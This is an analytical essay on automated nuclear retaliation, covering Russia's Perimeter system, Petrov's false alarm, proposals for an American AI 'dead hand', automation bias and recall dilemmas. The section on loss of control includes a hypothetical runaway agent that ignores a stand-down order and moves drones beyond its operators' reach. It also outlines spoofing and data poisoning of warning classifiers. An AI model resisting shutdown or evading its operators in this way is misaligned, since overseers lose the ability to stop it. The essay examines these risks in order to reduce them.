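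Schelling warned that a government can commit itself to a threat and then fail to communicate it convincingly, so that the opponent ignores it and both end up with the worst outcome. If the claim was true and the neighbour did not believe it, the drones would already be flying to the fuel depots by the time enemy troops were on the near bank, whereas a president who was bluffing could still keep the drones on the ground.

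## Automatic nuclear retaliation, from the Soviet Perimeter system to current proposals

The river president's problem is that the neighbour doubts a living leader would retaliate. Nuclear planners have also had to consider a decapitation strike, which tries to kill a country's leaders, or cut them off from their forces, before they can order a response. If it works, the chance of retaliation falls towards zero, however determined those leaders were. A dead hand addresses this second problem by preserving the ability to retaliate.

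Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes how a government commission in the late 1960s recommended absorbing a nuclear attack and then retaliating with whatever missiles survived. Soviet planners preferred this to launching on warning because their radars, which stood on Soviet soil, would have detected incoming missiles too late to give the leaders much time. But the strategy required a way to send a launch order to the missiles even after Moscow had been destroyed. Perimeter, which entered service in the mid-1980s, was one of several backup channels for that order.

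### How Perimeter would have launched the missiles

Much of the public description comes from Podvig, from Blair (1993), in *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons*, and from Valery Yarynich, one of the system's developers. Their accounts differ on an important point, but the sequence was roughly this:

1. In a crisis, the top leadership would send a preliminary command. In peacetime, Soviet missiles physically could not carry out a launch order, and this command opened the channels through which one could travel. It also authorised a reserve command post to issue the order if certain conditions held. It launched nothing by itself, so the leaders could send it without being sure that an attack was coming.
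2. Sensors would look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory by registering light, ground shock, radiation and air pressure.
3. Equipment would check whether the links to the General Staff, the military high command, still worked. If they did, and no further signs of attack appeared for somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, the system would treat the leadership as alive and shut down.
4. If the links were dead, authority to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, puts their number at three.
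5. Command rockets carrying radio transmitters would take off and fly over the missile fields for about half an hour. They would broadcast launch orders directly to the missiles, which could fire without any action by local crews.

The Soviets tested Perimeter on 13 November 1984. According to Blair, the General Staff sent an activating message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow. The station sent the launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. In flight, the rocket relayed the order to an intercontinental missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a test range on the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked both launches, 40 minutes apart, and at first saw nothing unusual in them.

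### Officers or a machine

The command rockets and the preliminary command are well attested, but step 4 is disputed. Blair, a former American missile-launch officer, interviewed Russians who had designed and run the system. He wrote that the small team in the bunker only carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. The Independent reported that other specialists at the time thought this unlikely but not impossible.

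Former Soviet officials gave conflicting accounts of whether the Soviet Union had built an automatic trigger for nuclear retaliation. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), prepared for the Pentagon, collects interviews with them, and *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) summarises what they said about the dead hand. General Andrian Danilevich said that the Soviets had explored automatic triggers, found them too dangerous and unreliable, and stopped work. Several others, including General Varfolomey Korobushin of the rocket forces, said that the automatic trigger was in place but would be switched on only in a crisis. However, Viktor Surikov, who worked on the design, recalled that the chief of the General Staff had rejected it on Korobushin's advice.

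A 1985 internal paper by Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party department for military industry, is stronger evidence than these memories. *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (Podvig, 2006) quotes Belyakov's complaint that nobody had paid enough attention to a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system". Someone in his post is unlikely to have complained about this if the system had already been running. The paper cannot show what happened after 1985, but Podvig later concluded from the same body of documents that the idea lacked support among the leaders and that Soviet command and control never operated in this mode.

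Podvig also suggests how Blair could have been right about the hardware but wrong about the launch decision. Missiles could launch without their local crews, but the system automated only the delivery of an order, which a person still had to give. It remains unknown how much freedom the officers in the bunker had to refuse.

Perimeter is still in service. The commander of Russia's rocket forces confirmed in 2011 that it was on combat duty (Ryabikhin, 2019, *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*). Ryabikhin also repeats a claim that its central component runs on AI software, but calls it unconfirmed. *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized* translates a November 2018 Russian news agency story reporting that Perimeter had been modernised. Two years later President Putin told officials to keep upgrading nuclear command systems in general (The Moscow Times, 2020). These reports don't establish whether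 Russia has since removed the officers. Podvig notes that Russian doctrine now mentions launching on warning, but thinks the basic procedures have probably stayed the same.

### Why the officers stayed

A sensor can register a nuclear explosion without showing whether it was an attack. Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated against a single missile, or even a single nuclear detonation, because they might have taken it for an accident. An automatic trigger would have needed a rule for such cases, written in advance by people who had never faced such a case. The designers also wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

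The risk remained even with officers in the bunker. RAND analysts treat a false indication from the dead hand as one of three main routes to an accidental nuclear war with Russia. The officers could have refused to launch, but they would have been cut off from their superiors, with instruments indicating explosions above them and few independent grounds for refusing.

Yarynich argued that Perimeter discouraged hasty decisions. A leader warned of an attack may feel forced to launch at once, because waiting could mean losing the ability to respond. With Perimeter switched on, the leader could wait to see whether any bombs fell, knowing that the missiles would still launch if the warning proved true. If the warning was false, there would be no explosions and Perimeter would not launch the missiles. This argument depends on the system waiting for actual explosions.

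### A deterrent that nobody announced

Belyakov's proposal included the bracketed phrase "with a notification to the adversary". Telling the Americans that the automatic mode was on might have discouraged them from trying a decapitation strike. But the Soviet government never adopted the proposal, and it did not try to explain even the ordinary principles of its command system to the United States. The system became widely known only in 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

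Perimeter lost most of its value as a threat because it was kept secret. It could still calm Soviet leaders, because Yarynich's argument depends only on their knowing about it.

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), however, say in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that the United States learned of Perimeter and used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not target Soviet leaders directly. They give no date or document for this, but if they are right, the system did deter through leaks. Announcing it might not have worked either. Podvig points out that the Soviet Union's 1982 pledge not to use nuclear weapons first met considerable scepticism. Russian politicians have since spoken more openly. In 2025 the former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the dead hand in an online quarrel with Donald Trump, who responded by announcing that two nuclear submarines would move.

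### American and British ways of outliving the leadership

Other nuclear states have faced the same problem and delegated different kinds of authority to solve it. From the 1960s until 1991, the US Emergency Rocket Communications System carried radio transmitters on rockets, much as Perimeter does. People had to issue the order before a rocket could broadcast it, and the crews who received it had to carry it out. Horowitz (2026) makes a similar point in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* about American launch messages, which a human had to activate before automated equipment delivered them to commanders.

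The United States also relied on pre-delegation. Blair reports that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil, conditions much like Perimeter's.

In Britain, each new prime minister writes identical letters to the commanders of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines, and each letter is kept in a safe on board. If a commander concludes that an attack has destroyed the British government, the commander opens the letter and learns whether to retaliate, hold back, use their own judgement or join an ally's forces. To determine whether the government has survived, commanders reportedly check, among other things, whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting.

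| Arrangement | Detects | Names the attacker | Issues the threat | Starts | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter, with officers | sensors | planners, in advance | nobody at first | officers, once leaders have activated it | leaders, if contact survives |
| Emergency Rocket Communications System | people, with warning sensors | people | people | people | people, until missiles launch |
| US pre-delegation | commander | commander | nobody openly | commander | commander, until missiles launch |
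| Letters of last resort | submarine commander | submarine commander | government, without revealing the orders | submarine commander, as the letter directs | submarine commander, until missiles launch |
| Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode | machine | machine | president | machine | not stated |

Perimeter's sensors could detect nuclear explosions but could not identify the attacker, so its planners had to assume an enemy beforehand, presumably the United States. A British submarine commander, by contrast, may have days to find out who attacked, because an enemy is unlikely to find the submarine in that time. The letters of last resort also leave an enemy uncertain, because each prime minister may have ordered or forbidden retaliation and the enemy cannot count on either.

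### The case for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, argue that warning time is shrinking. In the 1950s, Soviet bombers would have needed hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut this to about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles to about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, may arrive six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles may arrive with no warning and could destroy the command network before the president has decided how to respond. An enemy who thinks this would work has less reason to fear retaliation.

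They consider three remedies that leave people in charge, and find drawbacks in each:

- The United States could build forces that survive a surprise attack, for instance by putting missiles on roads and railways. This would be a radical change to existing plans, and it accepts that many Americans will die before any response.
- It could strike first when intelligence shows that an attack is coming, which they call antithetical to American values.
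- It could place its own fast missiles near Russia and China to frighten them into arms control, but that fails if one of them refuses to negotiate.

Their fourth option is an AI system. The president would decide in advance how to answer each kind of attack. The AI would detect an attack, choose the appropriate response from the approved list and direct the forces to carry it out. Lowther and McGiffin concede that AI has numerous failures, and that a program can't learn nuclear war through repeated play as it can learn the board game Go. They say their main concern is the shrinking decision time, not this particular solution.

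They present their system as more capable than Perimeter because it would assess an incoming attack for itself, but this also makes it more dangerous. Perimeter waits for nuclear explosions on home soil and silence from the leadership, whereas the American system could respond to missiles still in the air. It could therefore launch on a false warning, the mistake Yarynich wanted Perimeter to prevent.

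### Replies to the proposal

*Whither Skynet* (O'Brien, 2019) argues that the new Russian weapons change little. Hypersonic gliders are harder to track than ordinary intercontinental missiles but slower over a long flight, so they give the president more time. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, could hit a port but not the headquarters of US nuclear forces in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines off the American coast do threaten Washington, but they have for decades.

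O'Brien also doubts that an automated system could interpret a crisis. An enemy would feed it misleading data beforehand, then attack the satellites and communication lines it relied on. A Go program always has the position of every stone, but a command system under attack might lack the data to determine whether a silent radar had been bombed or had broken down. Its designers could make it tolerate missing data, but O'Brien asks how it would then do better than the people it replaced.

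O'Brien suggests cheaper measures against the risk of decapitation: mobile command posts, spare communication links, mid-air refuelling for the president's aircraft, and letters of last resort for American submarines. These address Lowther and McGiffin's strongest point, that a surprise attack might leave nobody able to give the order. The president would still have no more than six minutes to decide, but a country does not need to decide that quickly if its submarines will survive.

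Horowitz told Field much the same in 2019, saying that a country with a secure second-strike capability can absorb changes in the speed of attack because it can always retaliate later. Lowther and McGiffin object that a second strike means a first strike has already landed. That is true, but launching a few minutes sooner would not stop the first strike from landing. A dead hand saves lives only if it deters the attack, and submarines that the enemy cannot find should deter it too.

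### The 2024 version

Five years later, Lowther and McGiffin proposed a more detailed design in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024). Soon after taking office, the president would review a comprehensive set of attack scenarios with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warnings faster and show the president the earlier choice that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, the system itself would match the attack to the closest scenario and authorise the chosen response. During a crisis, the president could switch from manual to automatic mode and tell the adversary, much as Belyakov had proposed in Moscow in 1985.

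The manual mode addresses a real weakness. The president would have less than ten minutes to decide and, according to Lowther and McGiffin, does not take part in the exercises that rehearse the decision. Thinking it through in peacetime is probably better than considering it for the first time during an attack, and it doesn't require automatic launch. But a suggested response on a screen can be hard to resist. Field describes a study of pilots who said they would never act on an automated engine-fire alert without other evidence. In a simulator, they acted on the alert alone and afterwards recalled supporting evidence that had never existed.

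To prevent false alarms, Lowther and McGiffin would have several differently designed algorithms assess each piece of data. The system would pass on an assessment only if all the algorithms agreed, and a human would step in if they did not. If three algorithms each wrongly report an attack in one test out of a hundred, and their errors are unrelated, all three will be wrong together in only one test out of a million. But nobody has a large collection of real nuclear attacks to train them on, and algorithms trained on the same simulations may make the same mistakes. If their errors always coincide, the combined system will still wrongly report an attack in one test out of a hundred.

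Requiring agreement also makes the system slower to recognise a real attack. If each algorithm detects 95 per cent of real attacks, and their misses are unrelated, all three will detect only about 86 per cent of them. In the rest, roughly one in seven, a person would have to sort out the disagreement within the few minutes that the machine was supposed to save.

Lowther and McGiffin say that their design avoids giving AI decision-making authority because the president has chosen a response to each imagined attack beforehand. But the machine would still decide whether an attack was under way and which of the imagined attacks it most resembled.

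### Horowitz on confidence and trust

Horowitz's article generalizes the argument about secure forces, predicting that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI in its nuclear forces in dangerous ways. Automation makes retaliation faster but somewhat less reliable. A state that could still retaliate a day after an attack gains little from the speed, while one that expects to lose its missiles in the first hour may accept the lower reliability.

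The second part of the theory concerns trust. Horowitz describes three periods in the life of a technology:

- At first, people trust it more than its performance deserves. This is when automation bias is most dangerous. Horowitz cites the US Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, after false confidence in their system for telling friend from foe.
- After disappointments, people may trust it less than they should, even as it improves. Union generals in the American Civil War kept muzzle-loading rifles when better breech-loading ones were available.
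- With experience, trust and performance come into line.

A state in the first period might hand its early warning to an algorithm that isn't ready. In the second, it might reject one that would have exposed a false alarm and given its leaders more time. Horowitz adds that a little too much distrust may be useful in early warning, since it keeps people looking for errors. Countries may go through these periods at different times, so one government may be overconfident about the kind of system its rival refuses to buy.

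Horowitz acknowledges that there is hardly any evidence yet on how armed forces will use AI in nuclear systems. The Soviet case partly fits the prediction but also complicates it. Podvig writes that in the 1970s the Soviets were fairly confident that many of their missiles would survive an attack and could be launched if the order got through. They worried that it wouldn't, and built Perimeter to carry it. Second-strike confidence therefore depends on whether a state expects both its weapons and its means of commanding them to survive, and it may be confident of one but not the other.

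### Three kinds of nuclear state

A state with a large and well-hidden arsenal gains little from automatic launch. Podvig cites a Soviet document in which planners expected only about 15 per cent of their mobile launchers to survive an attack, yet counted on those survivors to destroy 80 targets in the United States. Such a state can wait before retaliating, and can protect its chain of command with spare headquarters or sealed letters. It might still use AI to sort through warnings, since faster detection could give leaders more time to think.

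Suppose a smaller power has 20 mobile launchers. At the same survival rate it would keep three, and perhaps none if enemy drones and image-recognition software could follow its trucks. Horowitz doubts that destroying them all would be easy, because an attacker would have to track every launcher at once and hit them all before they moved. But the smaller power may fear such an attack anyway. A dead hand that waits for explosions would not help, since by then there might be nothing left to launch. The smaller power would be tempted to automate its response to a warning instead, and then one false alarm could launch all 20 missiles. More launchers or better hiding places would reduce that temptation, and Horowitz suggests that uncrewed vessels able to stay at sea for months might too.

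A system like Perimeter is most attractive to a government that fears decapitation. Such a government could instead delegate authority to its officers, as the United States did, but a dictator who worries about coups may not want generals to have that power. Horowitz thinks that such rulers might therefore take more risks with automation, though they also dislike giving up control to anything. He names North Korea and, more tentatively, Pakistan as countries that may find automation tempting because they see their nuclear forces as highly vulnerable.

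Such a country would probably have to build its dead hand with poorer information. Ryabikhin wrote in 2019 that only Russia and the United States had full-scale systems for detecting a missile attack. The trigger would also be harder to define. Perimeter requires both nuclear explosions and a broken link to the leadership, but an enemy with accurate conventional missiles could kill a dictator without using a nuclear weapon. A system that waited for a nuclear explosion would not respond to that attack, but without that condition it might launch because of a power cut, a cyberattack or a coup.

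## The ways control over a retaliating system can be lost

Control over a retaliating system is lost when the people responsible for it can no longer reliably direct, limit or stop it. This can happen through error, as when a dead hand launches because of a power cut. It can also happen when a system responds to a real invasion and keeps firing after both governments have agreed to stop, even though it may be working exactly as its builders specified.

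Writers on AI safety often use "loss of control" more narrowly. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, apply it to AI systems that act with substantial autonomy and pursue objectives their operators cannot reliably predict, constrain or override. This definition fits a misbehaving AI agent well, but a state can also lose control of a simple tripwire.

### Five failures

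Each of these failures could happen to the river president's system:

- In a false trigger, nobody has crossed the red line. The neighbour practises bridge-building on its own bank, a flood carries six pontoons across the river, and the system counts them as a landing.
- In a disproportionate response, the attack is real but the system answers it more heavily than its owners would have authorised. Forty soldiers seize a customs post, and the system cuts off electricity to eleven million people.
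- Capture or deception means that an adversary takes over the system or feeds it false information. A third country that wants the other two at war forges the radio traffic and satellite images of an invasion.
- In an unstoppable response, the attack is real and the retaliation goes as planned, but the leaders want to end it and can't. Nine hours into the war, the neighbour's generals depose the ruler who ordered the invasion and offer to withdraw. The president accepts, but the drones have no means of receiving a stop order and carry on for four days.
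- A runaway agent pursues its task, or some other goal, against its operators' wishes. The president orders the agent to stand down. Its task is to make any invader lose more than it gains, and standing down would leave the invader ahead, so it moves the drones to airstrips that the army cannot reach.

A response can become unstoppable without any malfunction. The system's sensors can be accurate, and it can identify the right attacker and hit the targets on its list without having been hacked. Leaders still lose control if their wishes change and nobody has given the system a way to take account of that.

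It is harder to tell whether a disproportionate response is a loss of control, because that depends on what the owners intended. If the president had announced that the system would black out the neighbour's power grid in response to any incursion, doing so over a customs post would be a harsh policy, but the president would still be in control of it.

| Failure | Main remedy | What the remedy leaves unsolved |
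|---|---|---|
| False trigger | Different kinds of sensor, a human check, waiting for physical evidence | A real attack that the leaders no longer want to avenge |
| Disproportionate response | Fixed limits on range, targets and number of weapons | A limited strike on the wrong country |
| Capture or deception | Fewer network connections, authenticated orders, guarded training data | Faults in the system's own judgement |
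| Unstoppable response | A stop channel that survives the war, or an automatic expiry time | A strike that does its damage before anyone can stop it |
| Runaway agent | Narrow permissions, and a shutdown that the agent cannot influence | Honest errors by an obedient system |

Some of these remedies work against each other. To prevent capture, engineers would make the system reject any stop order without a valid code. But if the president dies and the code is lost, no one can stop the response. Letting many people stop the system reduces that risk, but it gives the neighbour's hackers more ways in.

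Most of the remedies also have to be in place before anyone switches the system on. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that brittleness, opacity and vulnerability to attack are design problems that operators cannot fix, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely set by the time a weapon is deployed. It recommends certification before the government awards a contract.

### Petrov and the false alarm of 1983

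The most famous example of how a false trigger might begin involved a system with no authority to launch anything. On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite network that had formally entered service nine months earlier reported a missile launch from the United States, then several more within minutes. A computer algorithm classified the signals as a missile attack, and the alarm went up the chain of command automatically. The crew on duty checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. But the satellite's own picture, which they could also see, did not confirm the launches, and the officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported that the alarm was false.

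According to Podvig, Petrov had several reasons to doubt the alarm. A surprise attack was unlikely even in that tense autumn, the United States would not start a nuclear war with a handful of missiles, and false alarms were known to happen. Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77* puts the number of missiles at five and adds that ground radar showed nothing in the air. The software had mistaken sunlight reflecting off the tops of clouds for missiles.

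Most of these reasons came from outside the algorithm's data, which included nothing about how a sensible enemy would begin a war or about the algorithm's own poor record.

The popular story that Petrov single-handedly prevented a nuclear war is probably exaggerated. Podvig finds no evidence that higher command posts were preparing to treat the alarm as real, and thinks they would probably have recognised the error anyway. The most they could have done was send the preliminary command, which would have unlocked the launch channels without launching any missiles. Chatham House also says that Petrov's report may have averted this command. Even after it was sent, the Soviet leaders would still have waited for nuclear explosions on their own soil before launching.

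So two safeguards kept the false alarm from triggering retaliation: an officer's doubts and a procedure that required more than a warning. A system like Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode, which could respond to missiles still in the air, would remove both.

A false alarm can occur when the equipment is working properly. In January 1978, the commander of a Soviet radar site in the Far East wanted to show a visiting party official how the site worked, and ran the combat computer in training mode without telling headquarters. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. An army command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land.

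### Automation bias

The usual remedy for false triggers is to have a person check the machine, but that person may trust it too much, a tendency called automation bias. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish two forms: errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, in which they follow a machine that is wrong.

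*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) uses declassified documents to reconstruct a false alarm at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. At about 2.25 a.m. on 3 June, a display there showed two incoming submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. The officers had a second set of displays with data directly from the satellites and radars, and these showed no attack. NORAD, the command responsible for missile warning, also reported that no sensor had detected anything. Bomber crews still started their engines, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The alert lasted 33 minutes.

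The cause was a 47-cent chip that inserted the digit 2 at random into messages. It did so again three days later, and the bomber crews ran to their aircraft a second time, although by then everyone knew the system was producing false messages. Podvig observes that the operators' checklist had no step for doubting the display, and they apparently did not feel free to add one. An AI-generated assessment might be harder to challenge than a faulty number, because the officers at NORAD might not know how the software reached it.

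Breaking Defense reports that crews of Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile, fired 11 times in Iraq in 2003 and twice destroyed a friendly plane, first a British Tornado and then an American F-18. Three people died. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita found that in some of the friendly-fire incidents a person had confirmed an attack on a target the system had misidentified. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default because operators had so little time to decide, and training emphasised rote drills over judgement. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated. After the Tornado was lost, the Army introduced measures to put people firmly in charge, but a Patriot crew still shot down the F-18.

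Distrusting the machine can be just as deadly. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Its Aegis combat system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels, reported a military aircraft descending towards them.

Training seems to make people less likely to follow an AI's wrong advice, but no less likely to reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 university-educated members of the public of similar age in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, sometimes wrong, from what they were told was an AI or a human analyst, and could change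 their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets wrongly switched to follow it in 3.9 per cent of trials, against 9 per cent for the public. But both groups rejected correct advice about 45 per cent of the time.

The results on automation bias are encouraging, but the test was a quiz with nothing at stake, and the cadets were not yet officers. The public took it in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI had become much more familiar. The design also could not measure errors of omission, or distinguish participants' distrust of the AI from confidence in their own first answers.

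Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin also cite a review which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Petrov doubted the satellites partly because they were new and unreliable. An officer whose warning system had worked perfectly for twenty years would have less reason to doubt it, so more reliable machines may weaken the human check on them.

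### Too few attacks to learn from

Better sensors and software could reduce the number of false alarms that people have to catch, but developers have hardly any data from real attacks to train a classifier on. According to figures that Kempkey and colleagues cite, NORAD held over 20,000 first-stage conferences about possible missile attacks between 1977 and 1985, and 1,152 of them went on to a second stage. None of the conferences concerned a real attack, so a classifier trained on those records would have no examples of one.

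The alternative is synthetic data, artificial examples that often come from simulations. *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial-Intelligence-Enabled, Command and Control* (2021) calls this the only realistic way to train a command system for future high-intensity wars. It also warns that a detailed model of such a war is very hard to validate and likely to mislead, and quotes a warning that algorithms trained for strategic decisions may be useless where the simulation cannot rely on physics. Engineers can simulate a missile's flight fairly well because it obeys physical laws, but whether tanks lined up along a river are about to cross it depends on what their commanders intend.

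When attacks are rare, even an accurate classifier can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* recounts that in the first 30 days of the 2003 war, Patriot batteries faced nine missile attacks that they might have been expected to counter, while 41,000 aircraft sorties took place. Suppose a classifier recognised every missile and mistook only one sortie in a thousand for a missile. It would raise 9 correct alarms and 41 false ones, so more than four alarms in five would be wrong.

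The president's system would face a more extreme version of this problem. To limit false triggers to one in a thousand years, a system that judged once a day whether an invasion had begun could make at most one such mistake in 365,000 judgements. It would also have few or no real invasions to learn from.

### Enemies who choose the evidence

These estimates assume that errors occur by chance, but an adversary can cause them on purpose. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes two methods. In spoofing, an attacker crafts data that a neural network misidentifies with high confidence. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training examples so that the network learns the wrong patterns. The paper concluded that machine learning was not mature enough to run nuclear operations without human control.

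Researchers have studied spoofing heavily, but Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, reported that nobody had found a robust defence. They also explain why autonomy is difficult to secure. A standard precaution is to limit the points where an outsider can interact with a computer, for instance by disconnecting it from every network. But a system that judges whether a war has begun needs satellite images, radar tracks and perhaps news reports, and each of these gives an attacker a way in. The weak point may be a peripheral system, such as a communications satellite, that gets less protection because nobody thinks of it as part of the deterrent.

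The attacker may be a third party rather than the rival the system is meant to deter. Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* raises the possibility of a "catalytic" war, in which a state or terrorist group fakes an attack so that two other countries fight. It adds that leaders who know their warning system can be hacked may also distrust it when it shows no attack. In that case, the possibility of deception is enough to make it harder to confirm that no attack is under way.

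### The recall dilemma

A human leader who discovered a deception of this kind would want to recall the drones. The difficulty is that recall seems to weaken the threat:

1. An automated threat gains credibility by being hard to recall.
2. Keeping control of the response requires being able to recall it.
3. So the state buys credibility by giving up control.

The first premise is true of a government whose rival doubts its resolve, like the river president's. It matters less to a government whose threat is already believable, for instance because it is defending its own territory. In the survey experiments on a Russian threat over Estonia, members of the public found the automated threat more credible even when the scenario no longer specified who would make the final decision. Automation may therefore still add some credibility even if the system can be recalled.

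The first premise also assumes that the president can order a recall at will. A response that stops when the neighbour withdraws is just as frightening to a neighbour deciding whether to invade. It also improves assurance by giving the neighbour a reason to pull back. But the system has to judge whether the withdrawal is real, and this condition would not help a president who wants to stop for another reason, such as a large number of refugees.

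The second premise is too strong as well. A state can limit a response in advance by giving the drones fuel for one trip, a short list of targets, or software that shuts down after six hours. Nobody can recall such a response, but it cannot grow into a long war by itself. The dilemma is most severe for an open-ended response that is credible only because nobody can stop it.

There are four obvious ways to try to escape it.

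**A secret override.** The president announces that nobody can stop the system but keeps a stop code in a safe. A careful neighbour will suspect a bluff, but by the earlier arithmetic it will still be deterred as long as it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that no override exists. However, a secret override is hard to rehearse and easy to lose. If only the president knows about it, nobody can use it after the president dies. Sharing it with twenty officials would prevent that, but one of them may sell it.

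Stopping the system could require several keyholders to agree, so that one frightened or bribed official cannot cancel it. Avin and Amadae make the same point about arming nuclear weapons, where requiring two people to act together means an attacker has to compromise two insiders instead of one. But requiring agreement also makes a mistaken strike harder to stop. Suppose five keyholders each have an independent 70 per cent chance of being alive, reachable and willing to stop one. If any one of them can stop the strike, it will almost certainly be stopped. If three must agree, the chance is about 84 per cent, and if all five must agree, it is 17 per cent. The government can choose how many must agree, but requiring more than one always gives up some control. In a real war, the keyholders might also be in the same bunker, so their chances would not be independent.

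Extra keyholders have the opposite effect when their agreement is needed to start the response. Soviet procedure is believed to have required the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff to confer before sending the preliminary command. People lower in the chain of command can also act as a check. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an automatic order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, and the others recognised the order as a mistake. If copies of the same program had been running all the centres, they would probably all have obeyed.

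The system could delay retaliation for twelve hours after detecting an invasion. Evidence would accumulate, the pontoons would turn out to be empty, and the neighbour would have time to withdraw. Meanwhile, the system could take easily reversed steps, such as moving drones out of their hangars. Podvig regards the 1980 order to start the bombers' engines as arguably such a step. But the neighbour would also have twelve hours to bomb the hangars, so a delay suits forces that can survive an attack. And if the president can cancel the retaliation during the delay, the neighbour will use that time to pressure the president.

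A machine can be limited to passing authority to a person, as Perimeter, in Podvig's description, passes it to officers in a bunker. This protects against decapitation but does little to help the river president, because a duty officer can hesitate too. A government might pick officers who are unlikely to hesitate, but such people may also be less likely to question a false alarm.

The best of these options depends on why the state wanted the machine. If it fears a strike that kills its leaders, it can pass authority to a surviving officer and lose little. But if it wants to overcome its leader's reluctance to retaliate, it has to give up some control, and its best option is probably to keep the response small and brief.

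### How rare false triggers have to be

An invented example illustrates the trade-off a government would face. Without an automated system, a country has a 1 per cent chance of being attacked each year, and an attack would do 100 units of damage. Its expected loss is therefore 1 unit a year.

With the system, the yearly chance of attack falls to 0.5 per cent. But an attack now causes a loss of 150, because the automatic retaliation provokes a further reply. The expected loss from attacks is therefore 0.75 a year. A false trigger also causes a loss of 150, since the country wrongly struck will hit back.

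| Yearly chance of a false trigger | Expected loss per year | Chance of at least one in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 3% |
| 0.17% (once in 600 years) | 1.00 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 1.50 | 14% |

At a false-trigger rate of 0.1 per cent a year, the system is worth having, since 0.90 is less than 1.0. At 0.5 per cent a year, the country is 50 per cent worse off with the system than without it. At one false trigger in 600 years, it is equally well off either way.

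A yearly rate of 0.5 per cent gives a 14 per cent chance of at least one false trigger over 30 years. Over the same period, the system cuts the chance of being attacked from 26 per cent to 14 per cent. The chance of war, whether by attack or by mistake, therefore stays at about 26 per cent, and that war would do 50 per cent more harm.

The case for the system also depends on how well it deters attacks. If it cut the yearly chance of attack only to 0.8 per cent, the expected loss would be 1.2 even with no false triggers. In this example, the system has to prevent more than a third of attacks to reduce the expected loss.

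No government could confirm from experience that its system was safe enough. To be 95 per cent confident that false triggers occur less than once in 600 years, a government would need about 1,800 years of operation without one. It could run millions of simulated years instead, but the estimate would be only as accurate as the simulation.

With the same figures, whether a recall is worthwhile depends on how common false triggers are. Suppose that a recall would stop half of all false triggers, but would embolden the neighbour enough to raise the yearly chance of attack from 0.5 to 0.6 per cent. If false triggers start at 0.5 per cent a year, the recall lowers the expected loss from 1.5 to about 1.28. If they start at 0.1 per cent, it raises the loss from 0.90 to about 0.98. A state should therefore want a recall most when it trusts its machine least. This calculation understates the value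 of a recall, which could also shorten a real war and reduce the loss from an attack to below 150. It also leaves out the other country's losses, and a false trigger would kill people who had done nothing.

### Smaller wars and hasty deployment

Some governments will not wait until their systems are reliable. Kempkey and colleagues argued in August 2026 that research on AI and war focuses too much on great powers. They examine wars between smaller states, wars between a smaller state and a great power, civil wars, proxy wars and conflicts with armed groups. They suggest three ways these conflicts could make loss of control more likely or more harmful.

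First, a government at war may rush an AI system into use before anyone has made sure that it pursues the goals it was given, because every month of delay hurts the war effort. Second, a government that is short of officers and officials may use AI to replace them, which gives the system more information, more power to issue commands and less supervision. Third, failures are harder to handle in a war zone. Outsiders may not see what is happening or be able to tell whether an AI caused it, and they may lack the authority or safe access needed to shut the system down. AI systems from different armies could also interact in ways that none of their makers expected.

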